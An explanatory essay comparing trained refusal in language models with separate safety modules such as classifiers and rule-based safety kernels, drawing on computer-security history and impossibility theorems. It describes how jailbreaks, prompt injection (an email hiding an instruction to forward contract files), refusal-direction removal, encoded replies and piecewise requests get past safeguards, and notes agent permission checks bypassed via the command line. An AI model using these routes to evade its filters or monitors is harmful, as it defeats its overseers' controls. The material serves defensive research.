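# Separate Safety Modules and Trained-In Alignment: Which Is Harder to Bypass?

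## What is being compared

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. Companies that build chatbots, coding assistants and agents on these models have two main ways to stop their products from helping people do harm. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, which produces a monolithic aligned model, a single model that both does the work and decides what to refuse. Companies can also add a safety module, a separate component that blocks or changes unsafe inputs, outputs or actions.

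People get past both kinds of protection with well-chosen text alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that developers' safeguards help, but that frontier models still carry out harmful tasks when users prompt them in certain ways. It cites a 2025 study that collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production models. That count does not show whether separate modules would have resisted these attacks better than trained refusal.

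### How a model learns to refuse

Developers make a model in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. During pre-training, they expose it to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model has wide knowledge and little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base version of Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, and got harmful answers to about 69% of them. The aligned version gave no harmful answers.

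The difference between those versions comes from post-hoc alignment, the training done after a model has acquired its general abilities. Developers fine-tune the model on sample conversations, some of which contain refusals. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people rate well. Most also carry out adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. "Alignment" can also mean a match between a system's goals and its makers' intentions, but scientists do not know what goals, if any, today's models have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* points out that, in practice, the research therefore concerns only behaviour.

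Training shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until a refusal becomes the likely response to requests resembling those in the training data. It does not put a rule into the model, so a request in an unfamiliar form may not resemble the training examples enough to trigger a refusal. For example, researchers have observed more harmful behaviour from chatbots when a conversation is in a language that makes up little of the training data. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) contrast refusal in language models, which takes whatever form training produces, with traditional systems, where engineers explicitly design a safety mechanism and decide what happens when part of it breaks.

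Trained-in alignment can change little beyond the first few tokens of a reply. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the aligned Llama 2 opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin its replies with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Once past the first few tokens, the aligned model tended to continue much as the base model would. The researchers attribute this to the sample refusals people write, which do not start on a harmful answer and then break off, so the model gets hardly any practice at stopping midway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds another cause, which is that each new token a model generates tends to stay consistent with the ones before it.

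More recent work supports this. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained a small open model to answer harmful prompts with a stock refusal, an unrelated but fluent sentence, or a natural reply specific to each prompt. The model learned the stock refusal and the unrelated sentence about equally fast, within roughly 100 training steps. So it seems to have learned a fixed string only loosely connected to the request's content.

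These experiments used small open models. The weakness that most concerns Zhang and colleagues appears when someone trains the model further, which a person who only types prompts cannot do. Learned tendencies can also be strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models now resist most of the familiar attacks, although people keep finding new ones.

### Kinds of safety module

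GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface, web access and content processing. Safety modules are part of the system. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these modules, sorts them by position (before the model, inside it while it runs, or after it) and by method (fixed rules, a statistical classifier, or another language model).

A content classifier is itself a model trained to detect harmful text. Llama Guard, for example, assigns a risk category based on both the user's prompt and the reply.

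A safety kernel is a small program, usually ordinary code with fixed rules, that every consequential action must pass through. A payment agent's kernel might refuse any transfer to an account the owner has not listed, whatever the model writes to justify it. The idea comes from the reference monitor in computer security, a checker that nothing can bypass or tamper with and that is small enough to verify. Google has announced a similar limit on which sites Chrome's browsing agent can interact with.

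Other designs keep untrusted text away from the component that plans. In an email assistant, for example, one component reads incoming messages and passes on only a date and a sender, so the planning component never receives the messages' wording.

A module can also read the model's activations, the internal values that the model computes while processing text. In Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a probe that uses little compute screens all traffic by reading the activations of Claude, the company's model, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier.

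### Degrees of separation

A separate safety module may have its own weights or code, its own view of the input, its own authority to block, and its own way of deciding. Many modules have only some of these.

| Safeguard | Own weights or code | Own view | Own authority to block | Own way of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | No | No | No | No |
| Same model, asked to check its own reply | No | Partly: a fresh look at the reply | Yes, if the surrounding software acts on the verdict | No |
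| Probe on activations | Yes, but small | The model's internal state | Yes | Partly: it depends on the model's own processing |
| Content classifier | Yes | Request, reply or both | Yes | Learned from examples, as the model's is |
| Safety kernel | Yes | The proposed action | Yes | Fixed rules |

A safety module can see too much of the input or too little. In Chrome, a second model called a critic vets the agent's actions, and Google isolates it from untrusted content so that the text of a malicious web page does not reach it. Content classifiers have had too little context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes vulnerabilities in an earlier generation that examined outputs in isolation, and its replacement judges each reply within the full conversation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also recommends that filters read the conversation history, because a user can spread harmful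 intent over several turns.

Safety modules also differ in what they are authorized to do. A deployer can set a module to log an event, flag it, change the content, block it or shut the system down. A module that only logs may help investigators later, but it doesn't stop the attacker from getting the forbidden result.

A more separate safety module is not necessarily harder to bypass. *AI Security Leaderboard* argues that monitors that read a model's activations are often harder to bypass than filters that see only text, because the monitors are tied to the model's own computation. If that is right, the extra information a module gets from the model partly makes up for its loss of independence.

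Researchers also disagree about where the boundary lies. Circuit Breakers is a method that disrupts a model's processing when harmful internal states arise. The survey by Wang and colleagues classes it as a guardrail, while *SafeDream* (2026) and Coalson and Hong class it with training because it changes the model's weights. A result about Circuit Breakers can therefore count for either design, depending on which classification is used.

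Systems that use only one of these designs are becoming less common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. The question is therefore often what a module adds to a model that already refuses many requests.

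Wang and colleagues give the condition for a successful attack on such a combination:

attack succeeds = (module allows the text it inspects) AND (the model's reply is harmful)

For a fixed set of prompts, a module that only blocks cannot make attacks more successful. How much it helps depends on how many of the attacks it stops would otherwise have got past the trained refusal. The survey therefore distinguishes two measures. The pass guardrail rate is the share of attacks that the module lets through, and the attack success rate is the share that obtain the forbidden result from the whole system. A module can have a low pass guardrail rate and still add little protection if it mostly blocks requests that the model would have refused.

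### Attacks and failures

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that works across many harmful requests. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because attackers can reuse them. Some jailbreaks are more universal than others, so testers need a cut-off. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* looked for an attack that got answers to all eight of their target questions, with about as much detail as an undefended model would give.

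Prompt injection differs in who supplies the text. The attacker hides an instruction in data that the system will read, and the system treats it as a command, often against the interests of its own user. According to Google, the instruction can be in a malicious site, third-party content embedded in a page or a user review, and it can lead to unwanted payments or the theft of sensitive data. Both kinds of attack use only text. Someone with a copy of a model's weights can bypass a separate safety module more easily, by running the model without it.

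Safeguards can also fail without an attack. A silent failure occurs when a module stops protecting the system but everything appears to work normally. For example, if a software update caused a classifier to receive blank text, it would pass everything, and users would notice nothing. When a checker is unavailable or its result is uncertain, a fail-open system lets requests through, which keeps the product running. A fail-closed system blocks them, including some that are harmless.

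Coalson and Hong apply this pair of terms to trained refusal. Researchers can estimate a "refusal direction" inside a model, roughly the average difference between its activations on harmful prompts it refuses and on harmless prompts. In four models, removing that direction alone sharply raised attack success, even though other internal features also contribute to refusal. Six different jailbreaks all weakened this direction, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong call the trained mechanism fail-open because the models complied when part of it failed.

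### Conditions of a fair comparison

Studies of trained refusal and studies of safety modules often use different models, attacks and settings. A fair comparison needs the same underlying model, the same rate of false refusals, the same attacker effort, and an attacker who adapts to the defence.

The underlying model can matter more than the defences added to it. In every condition of the single-prompt tests in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a strongly aligned model with no added defence did better than a weakly aligned model with one. When attacks ran over several turns with a monitor active, their success rate still ranged from 5% to 75.7% depending on the model. Comparing one company's model plus a filter with another company's model alone would therefore largely measure the difference between the models.

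A false refusal occurs when the safeguards block a harmless request. A system that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the false refusal rate. Training can cause false refusals as easily as a filter can. Coalson and Hong tested one existing training method on Llama 2 and saw average attack success fall from 14.2% to 2.2%, but the share of harmless but alarming-looking prompts that the model answered also fell, from 72% to 30%. The share of ordinary prompts it answered fell only from 99.3% to 96.6%, so a test that used those alone would have missed most of the increase in false refusals.

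Developers can directly adjust how a classifier balances blocking harmful requests against allowing harmless ones. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers have a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that they block out of caution, and that it made this band wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The way false positives are counted can also skew the comparison. *SafeDream* cautions that its own test protocol gives alignment-based methods a natural advantage on this measure.

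Effort includes the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Figures for one attempt and for a hundred are therefore not comparable, even when both are called attack success rates. The attacker's knowledge also matters. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) note in *DecipherGuard* that an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs must work by trial and error, while one who knows which model is in use can plan.

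Finally, the attacker must be free to adapt to the defence. Yang and colleagues found that existing classifiers blocked 24% to 37% less when harmful requests were written as jailbreaks than when they were stated plainly. Their improved module stopped about 92% of jailbreak prompts from ten methods, but all ten were older than the module, so none had been designed to beat it. The 92% figure is therefore probably an upper limit. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites evidence that testing without an adaptive attacker systematically overestimates robustness. That evidence came from trained alignment, where simple adaptive jailbreaks had got past safety-trained models in the Llama, Claude and GPT families. A study that adapts its attacks to one design but tests the other with a fixed list of old prompts will favour the design tested with the list.

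## The case for a separate safety kernel, and the main objections

### Origins in computer security

The idea of a small, separate checker is much older than language models. In the early 1970s the US Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share computers. Most defences at the time kept outsiders away from the machine but gave no protection against malicious users with legitimate access. Anderson (1972) set out to counter that threat in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. A chatbot user is in a similar position, because the company has already given them access.

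Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, a mechanism compares the attempt with a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements for that mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it. If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It always runs. If designers exempt some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
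- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson found that the commercial systems of his day fell short. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program had to call the supervisor, the privileged part of the operating system, to read or write files, and most of the supervisor ran with that check switched off. Even if the supervisor counted as the checker, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it several times. Anderson put little weight on failed break-in attempts, because they don't show whether a system is secure.

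*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple. Ordinary users don't try to gain improper access, so flaws that allow it go unnoticed in normal use, and engineers have to find them by inspecting the program line by line. "Fail-safe defaults" means the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. "Complete mediation", according to the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, requires a check on every access to every object.

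A payment agent that can pay only listed accounts has fail-safe defaults, whereas trained refusal and most content classifiers allow anything they do not identify as harmful.

By 1981 engineers had built several security kernels, the software that did this checking. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes a recurring problem with them. A kernel that enforces one rule everywhere soon interferes with ordinary work. Rushby's example is the program that queues documents for a printer. It has to read secret documents, so it runs at the highest security level, but the kernel's rules then stop it from deleting the less secret files it has finished printing. Engineers exempted the program from the rule. Once a system has such exemptions, the kernel alone no longer determines whether it is secure, and someone has to verify the exempt programs too. For the ACCAT Guard,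 which passed messages between a highly classified computer system and a less classified one, that verification took far more resources than planned.

Rushby proposed splitting a system into isolated parts, joined only by a few known channels. A separation kernel keeps the parts isolated on a single machine and enforces no other policy. Small trusted components enforce the rest. He described a device that encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. User data goes through the encryption unit, but message headers have to travel around it unencrypted. The software that handles the unencrypted data is too large and complex to verify, so a simple "censor" checks that whatever bypasses the encryption unit looks like a header. Some information could still leak, but the censor reduces the amount to a level the designers can accept. In a system built on a language model, the model takes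 the place of the unverifiable software.

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, considered whether the structure of security kernels, which protect information, could also prevent accidents. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", meaning that the system will not do particular wrong things.

Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, restated this result as two conditions and applied them to a real type of system. The kernel must control every variable that the safety rule mentions, and nothing outside the kernel may be able to make the rule false. For a safety rule P, the second condition is:

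P(α) holds for every α in op*

Here op* is the set of all possible sequences of operations, inside or outside the kernel. The condition therefore assumes nothing about the rest of the software, which an adversary could have written. One of Ammann's rules for traffic lights is that, in normal operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light. The kernel rejects any command that would break this rule, however badly the rest of the controller behaves. The kernel guarantees only safety, so the lights could still stay red forever.

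### The argument in four premises

Applied to language models, the argument for a safety kernel runs as follows:

1. Shared channel: prompt attacks work because instructions and data reach the model by the same channel.
2. Separate authority: that text cannot change a module that has its own code and its own authority to block.
3. Complete mediation: everything that matters passes through the module.
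4. Correct judgement: the module is right about what to allow.

The shared channel explains why the model needs a safeguard outside it. The other three premises support the conclusion that no text can cause a forbidden effect, and all three must be true for it to hold. They resemble Anderson's requirements, but Anderson could take the list of permissions as given because the military already had rules about who could read what. For AI systems, deciding what to permit is often the hardest part.

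There is good evidence for the shared channel in agents. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents with operating systems. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the contents of files and the results from tools all reach one model, which cannot tell them apart. By default, whatever the model outputs then runs with the user's full authority. This explains prompt injection well, but it explains jailbreaks less well, because there the attacker is the user and is entitled to give instructions. Separating instructions from data would not prevent jailbreaks, because the same computation handles both the request and the trained refusal, and certain wordings keep the refusal from taking effect.

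A rule-based kernel has separate authority almost by construction, because code that compares an address with a list does the same thing whatever an email contains. A content classifier's weights do not change in use either, but its verdict depends on text that the attacker may have written, so one message can target both the model and the classifier. Li and colleagues tested deployed coding agents and found a model-based permission monitor that received text the agent controlled. Google isolates its Chrome critic from web content to reduce this kind of exposure. Safety rules in the model's own prompt have no separation, and Li and colleagues judge that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements.

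Complete mediation depends on how engineers connect the module, for any kind of module. This is fairly easy in a chatbot, where every reply leaves by the same route, but agents have many routes. Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks sat in individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the command line. Anderson had found much the same flaw in the Honeywell system, where a check existed but important operations ran without it. Li and colleagues tested whether boundaries hold and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

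Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to the designers' assumptions. Operating system designers assume that a running program may be hostile, while agent designers assume that the model will cooperate. Anderson made a similar complaint about computer manufacturers, who had planned only for accidents. He thought a system designed that way had little chance of becoming secure later. His warning applies to companies that add a checker to an agent that already has dozens of tools.

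Correct judgement is where the two kinds of module differ most, as the table shows.

| Premise | Rule-based kernel | Content classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared channel | Can avoid it by receiving only a few fixed fields | Usually takes in the attacker's text, as the model does |
| Separate authority | Holds, if text cannot alter the code or its lists | Holds in part: the weights are fixed, but wording can sway the verdict |
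| Complete mediation | Holds only if every action goes through it | Holds only if all relevant text goes through it |
| Correct judgement | Engineers can verify the written rule, but the rule may miss the harm | Covers harms that no rule describes, with errors that nobody can rule out |

### An email with a hidden instruction

An office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and deal with anything routine. One message, which appears to come from a supplier, contains an ordinary question about an invoice and hidden text telling the assistant to forward the files in the contracts folder to an outside address.

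If the assistant is a single aligned model with no separate safety module and full access to the mailbox, the outcome depends on whether the model treats the hidden text as information or as a command. Training makes it more likely to ignore the command, but if the training fails this time, the model sends the files.

Suppose the company adds a content classifier that scans incoming messages. If the hidden text resembles the injections in the classifier's training data, the classifier removes the message before the model receives it. But the attacker can try other wordings, and a request to forward files does not look harmful. Colleagues send each other such requests every day, so blocking them all would make the assistant useless. The company could add a second classifier that checks outgoing actions and compares the forwarding with what the worker asked for. This classifier would have better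 evidence, but it would still rely on learned judgement that can be wrong.

With a safety kernel, the company would instead write a rule that files may go only to addresses on a list approved by the worker. The model treats the hidden text as a command and tries to forward the files. The kernel receives the file name and the address, finds that the address is not on the list and blocks the action. The attacker's wording makes no difference, because the kernel never receives it. This works only if the kernel controls the list, as Ammann's first condition requires. If the model could add addresses, the attacker could tell it to add one, so the worker has to approve them on a separate screen. Several research groups have built agents on this general plan, some with more detailed rules about where data may go.

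The kernel protects only against what its rule covers. If the attacker has taken over the account of a supplier who is already on the list, the kernel lets the files through. If the assistant can also open web pages or share calendar entries, the information could leak through those actions unless the kernel checks them too. A rule about addresses also doesn't prevent attacks that involve no forwarding, such as getting the assistant to leave a competitor's lower price out of a summary.

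The kernel inconveniences honest users too. When the worker wants to send a contract to a new client, the kernel blocks the message until the worker approves the address. This is a false refusal, and if it happens often, the worker may start approving addresses without reading them.

### Versions in alignment theory

Several AI researchers have proposed a similar division between a component that plans and one that judges. Most of them focused on robots or on AI systems more capable than today's, rather than on prompt attacks.

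In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the robot's weapons, and it checks each proposed use of lethal force against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor permits the action only if no constraint forbids it and at least one requires it. The robot therefore does not fire by default, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle. However, the governor's decisions depend on the accuracy of the information it receives. If the robot's sensors and recognition software mistake a civilian for a soldier, the governor can apply its rules correctly and still permit an attack on the civilian.

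Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, placed the constraint inside the planning process. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described an agent with a world model, which predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module, which scores those results. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest expected cost. One part of the cost module learns from experience. Designers fix the other part, the intrinsic cost, and LeCun argued that it must stay immutable so that the agent's behaviour does not drift. An attacker who supplies text could not rewrite the intrinsic cost, but might cause errors in the learned components that provide its input.

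*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a framework for mathematically guaranteeing that an AI is safe. The framework has a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. A gatekeeper built on this framework would allow an action only if it came with such a proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the final checker could be small even if the planner were very large. However, the guarantee does not cover anything the world model leaves out or gets wrong.

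Bengio and colleagues (2025) went the other way and proposed a judge that is itself a powerful learned system. Their "Scientist AI", which they set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action a leads to harm in a context x, and it would block the action if

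P(harm | a, x) > τ

where τ is a limit that people choose. Such a judge could take account of harms that nobody had written down. It would not be small enough to analyse completely, so trust in it would rest on the quality of its probability estimates and on the claim that it has no goals.

These proposals differ in how they trade the range of harms a judge can consider against how confident people can be in its judgments. Arkin's governor applies a limited set of explicit constraints that people can inspect, while a Scientist AI could in principle consider any harm, but nobody could check its reasoning line by line.

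### Harm that no rule describes

Anderson's list of permissions works because its entries are precise statements, such as "this user may read this file." A rule like "do not help anyone build a weapon" is too imprecise to check the same way. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the harmful output is the text itself, and no short program can reliably tell a safe chemistry lesson from a dangerous one.

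Safety engineers partly solve this by writing rules about hazards, which are conditions that can lead to an accident, instead of trying to forbid the accident directly. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) gives the example of air traffic control. Whether two planes collide depends partly on how alert and skilled the pilots are, which the control system cannot determine. But the system can try to stop planes from coming within, say, two miles of each other horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Similarly, the rule about approved addresses controls a step that many leaks of confidential information require, without defining a leak.

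This approach suits actions with a few well-defined parameters, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It does not suit advice, which reaches the reader without a comparable step to control. A developer who wants to block dangerous advice has to use a learned judge, and the strongest parts of the argument for a kernel then no longer apply.

Even where rules are possible, someone has to choose the right ones. Rushby cites evidence that most accidents stem from poor foresight and faulty requirements, so a system can meet its specification exactly and still be unsafe. Writing a familiar rule into code is also harder than it looks. Ammann mentions an assessment that used several versions of a traffic-light controller, most of which had hidden faults that could have caused accidents.

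### A judge that understands less than the model

A separate judge often has less information than the system it checks. In Ammann's example, traffic lights already have an external safety unit, which shuts down normal operation if conflicting signals change too quickly. It applies the same minimum delay of 2.6 seconds at every junction. An engineer might have specified six seconds for one junction, with four seconds of yellow followed by two seconds of red in all conflicting directions. The external unit would accept a five-second delay there because it does not have that junction's settings. A kernel inside the controller has those settings and would reject the change.

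The external unit's advantage is that it monitors the actual lights, so it can detect a short circuit that turns on two green lights at once even though the controller has issued only correct commands. Ammann therefore recommends using both.

A small content classifier may have the same handicap as the external unit. It may pass a request in a rare language or an indirect form that it cannot interpret, but that a large model can understand and answer. Theorists have proved limits of this kind for some filters. A larger classifier would understand more, but it would be harder to analyse, and text that misleads the main model might mislead it too. Access to the main model's activations, which some modules already have, can narrow the gap in understanding.

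A developer can also give the kernel an easier question to decide. The kernel in the email example can work with far less understanding than any classifier has, because it only has to compare an address with a list. The objection is therefore strongest when the decision depends on the meaning of a text, as it does in nearly all chatbot jailbreaks.

### Ways around a fixed constraint

If designers block one way of reaching a goal, a system that pursues the goal may take the next-best way still open. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. LeCun's design is exposed to it because the planner searches for outcomes with a low cost. If the intrinsic cost fails to penalise some harmful outcome, nothing steers the planner away from it. In a prompt attack, the attacker can do the searching instead, changing the request after each refusal until one version works.

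A list of forbidden things leaves open everything its writers did not think of, whereas a list of permitted things limits an attacker to misusing what the owner has approved, as in the case of the supplier's stolen account. Such misuse can still do serious damage, but people can review the permissions and work out the worst that each one allows, which they cannot do for everything a classifier might fail to recognise.

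Strict lists are inconvenient, so people add exemptions, as they did with the printer queue. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, observed that security kernels tended to become large, complex and unstructured. The pressure to add exemptions would probably be greater on a general-purpose assistant, since people buy one partly to do things nobody listed in advance. A kernel is easier to keep strict in a product with a narrow job, such as paying invoices.

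### A compact target

When one small component provides all the protection, an attacker only needs to gain control of that component. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), Vanderelst and Winfield gave a robot a separate ethical layer that predicted the results of its possible actions and favoured those that helped a person. A small change in how the layer scored those results made the robot competitive or aggressive instead, because it could use the same predictions to work against the person.

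Operating-system kernels have a similar weakness. Klein (2014) notes in a paper on the seL4 kernel that the rest of the system has no protection from kernel faults, and that a single kernel bug can potentially cause any amount of damage. Designers have responded by reducing the amount of privileged code. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight likewise see an advantage in verifying the properties of a small kernel instead of those of a large body of application software.

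Changing the robot's scoring required access to its software. An attacker who can only supply text lacks that access unless the kernel has a bug that text can exploit. Trained refusal can also be a compact target, and text can reach it, since jailbreaks weakened Coalson and Hong's refusal direction. A small kernel is therefore less exposed to this attacker than trained refusal is.

The objection is stronger when it concerns insiders and mistakes. Anderson worried that someone might insert a "trap door" while building or maintaining a system, and he wanted only people with full security clearance to write its security functions. An engineer can do similar damage by accident, since one wrong setting could silently remove the kernel's protection from every user at once.

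## What can be proved about trained alignment, filters and action monitors

Anderson pointed out that failed break-in attempts do not show that a system is secure. A proof can cover every text an attacker might send, including texts nobody has thought of, but it applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. The main theorems about trained alignment and filters rule out certain guarantees, while researchers have proved guarantees for monitors that check actions, under demanding conditions.

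### Behaviour that training makes rare but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model is safe from prompts once training has made a bad behaviour very unlikely. They treat the model as a probability distribution P over text and write it as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

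P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt, and post-hoc alignment makes α small. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for the behaviour in question. The model's score is the average score of the sentences it would produce.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the parts. First, the badly behaved part must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever prompt comes before. Second, the two parts must be distinguishable, meaning that when the badly behaved part generates a text, each sentence must on average raise by more than β the log-odds that the text came from that part.

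Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that pushes the model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The proof relies on a language model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. The attacker's prompt consists of sentences that P₋, the worst part of the model, would write. After n of them, the odds that the text comes from P₋ are roughly αe^(βn). However small α is, these odds become large once the prompt is long enough, and the whole model then behaves like P₋.

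The length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so making a behaviour much rarer lengthens the attacker's prompt only slightly. Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments with Llama models that log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and β is 5 to 20. A log(1/α) of 18 means that the badly behaved part has a weight of about one in 66 million. If further training made it a million times rarer, the attacker would need only 0.7 to 2.8 extra sentences.

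Wolf and colleagues also proved versions of the theorem for three common situations. When the developer adds a fixed prompt at the start to keep the model well behaved, the length of the attack grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's refusals are added to the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the attacker has to write more in total. If the system generates n replies and a judge picks the best-behaved one, the attacker needs (log n)/β more sentences, which is at most about 1.4 for a thousand replies. This last result assumes the judge must pick one of the replies, so it does not cover a classifier that can block them all.

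They tried the method on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with "agreeableness" as the behaviour. Since nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as the prompt. Their fitted values predicted that the aligned model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, which was close to the observed result. A default aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was about five times smaller in the base model, and conjectured that post-hoc alignment may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

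If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. A developer would struggle to confirm this by sampling, since the remaining weight might be one in 66 million. The experiments also concerned manners and opinions, whereas a model needs relevant knowledge to give dangerous instructions. Finally, the theorem covers only the model itself, and a separate classifier would have a good chance of recognising the prompt used in the proof, which is several sentences of openly bad text.

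### Instructions and data in one representation

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider prompt injection. Suppose a model reads trusted instructions s followed by untrusted text u. Let Y be the resulting probabilities of all its possible actions, and let Π keep only the control decisions: whether to refuse, authorise a tool, route a request or write to memory. The model has "semantic-faithful control" if, for all such inputs,

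u ≡ u′ implies ΠY(s‖u) = ΠY(s‖u′)

where u ≡ u′ means that the two texts have the same meaning in different forms, such as two encodings of one request. A model with this property may refuse a request because of what it means, but not because of how someone has written it.

The theorem covers systems that meet three conditions:

- Instructions and untrusted text go through the same internal representation.
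- No unforgeable label records where each token came from.
- The control decisions come out of that shared computation.

Trained refusal in an ordinary chatbot meets all three.

A word has the same initial vector whoever wrote it, so a test that uses only representations will sometimes misclassify data as instructions. When data and instructions are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups and equals 1 only if they never overlap. Depending on the tokenizer, 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages. Pant and colleagues have to assume that the groups also overlap in the model's deeper layers, and their measurements on one small Llama model are consistent with that assumption.

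Next, the attention mechanism has to mix untrusted text into the internal states that determine the control decisions, because otherwise the model could not respond to its user. Finally, people can write the same request in an unlimited, or at least enormous, number of ways. Training covers finitely many of them, and correct behaviour on those does not prove correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a system. Their proof supports only a weaker conclusion, that finite training cannot certify the property. The proof does not produce a text on which a given model fails. A model that had learned to refuse everything would meet all three conditions and still have perfect semantic-faithful control. The property is also so strict that a change of one millionth in the probability of refusal violates it.

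In the paper's own test, two small open models refused the harmful request under all five injection techniques, and only features such as the length and wording of their replies changed. Attacks published in 2023 are better evidence that real models fail, because adding meaningless strings to a harmful request made models comply when they would otherwise have refused.

The theorem does not cover external policy engines, which decide on tool use without relying on the model's internal states. This exception favours a safety kernel much more than a content classifier, because developers also train classifiers on a finite sample of the ways to write a harmful request, and the last step of the argument applies equally to them.

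### Judging the meaning of a text

Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship: A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?* that filtering text by its meaning is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can get every case right. This is because a text can contain a computer program, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever do something forbidden.

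*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives an argument of this kind that no checker can always tell whether a software tool might make a forbidden request. For any computation, someone could build a tool that runs it and then makes a forbidden request if it finishes. A checker that was always right about such tools could also tell whether any computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

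This rules out only a checker that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. As David and colleagues acknowledge, a filter can still block every program that it cannot show to be harmless, but this leads to more false refusals. Those refusals could make a chatbot that writes a lot of code much less useful.

Glukhov and colleagues also made two arguments that are closer to practice. If a model can follow an instruction to transform its reply in some reversible way, a filter that cannot reverse the transformation receives text with no recognisable connection to the content. A user can also obtain a forbidden result in pieces, each of which is acceptable, and put them together outside the system. This attack would succeed even if the filter classified every piece correctly, so better classification of individual texts would not help. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommended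 treating the problem as one of computer security as well as machine learning.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter has to examine every request, so developers want it to use much less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that this difference alone can be enough to defeat the filter. An attacker can write a request so that interpreting it takes more computation than the filter can do, but no more than the model can. The model then answers a request that the filter could not recognise.

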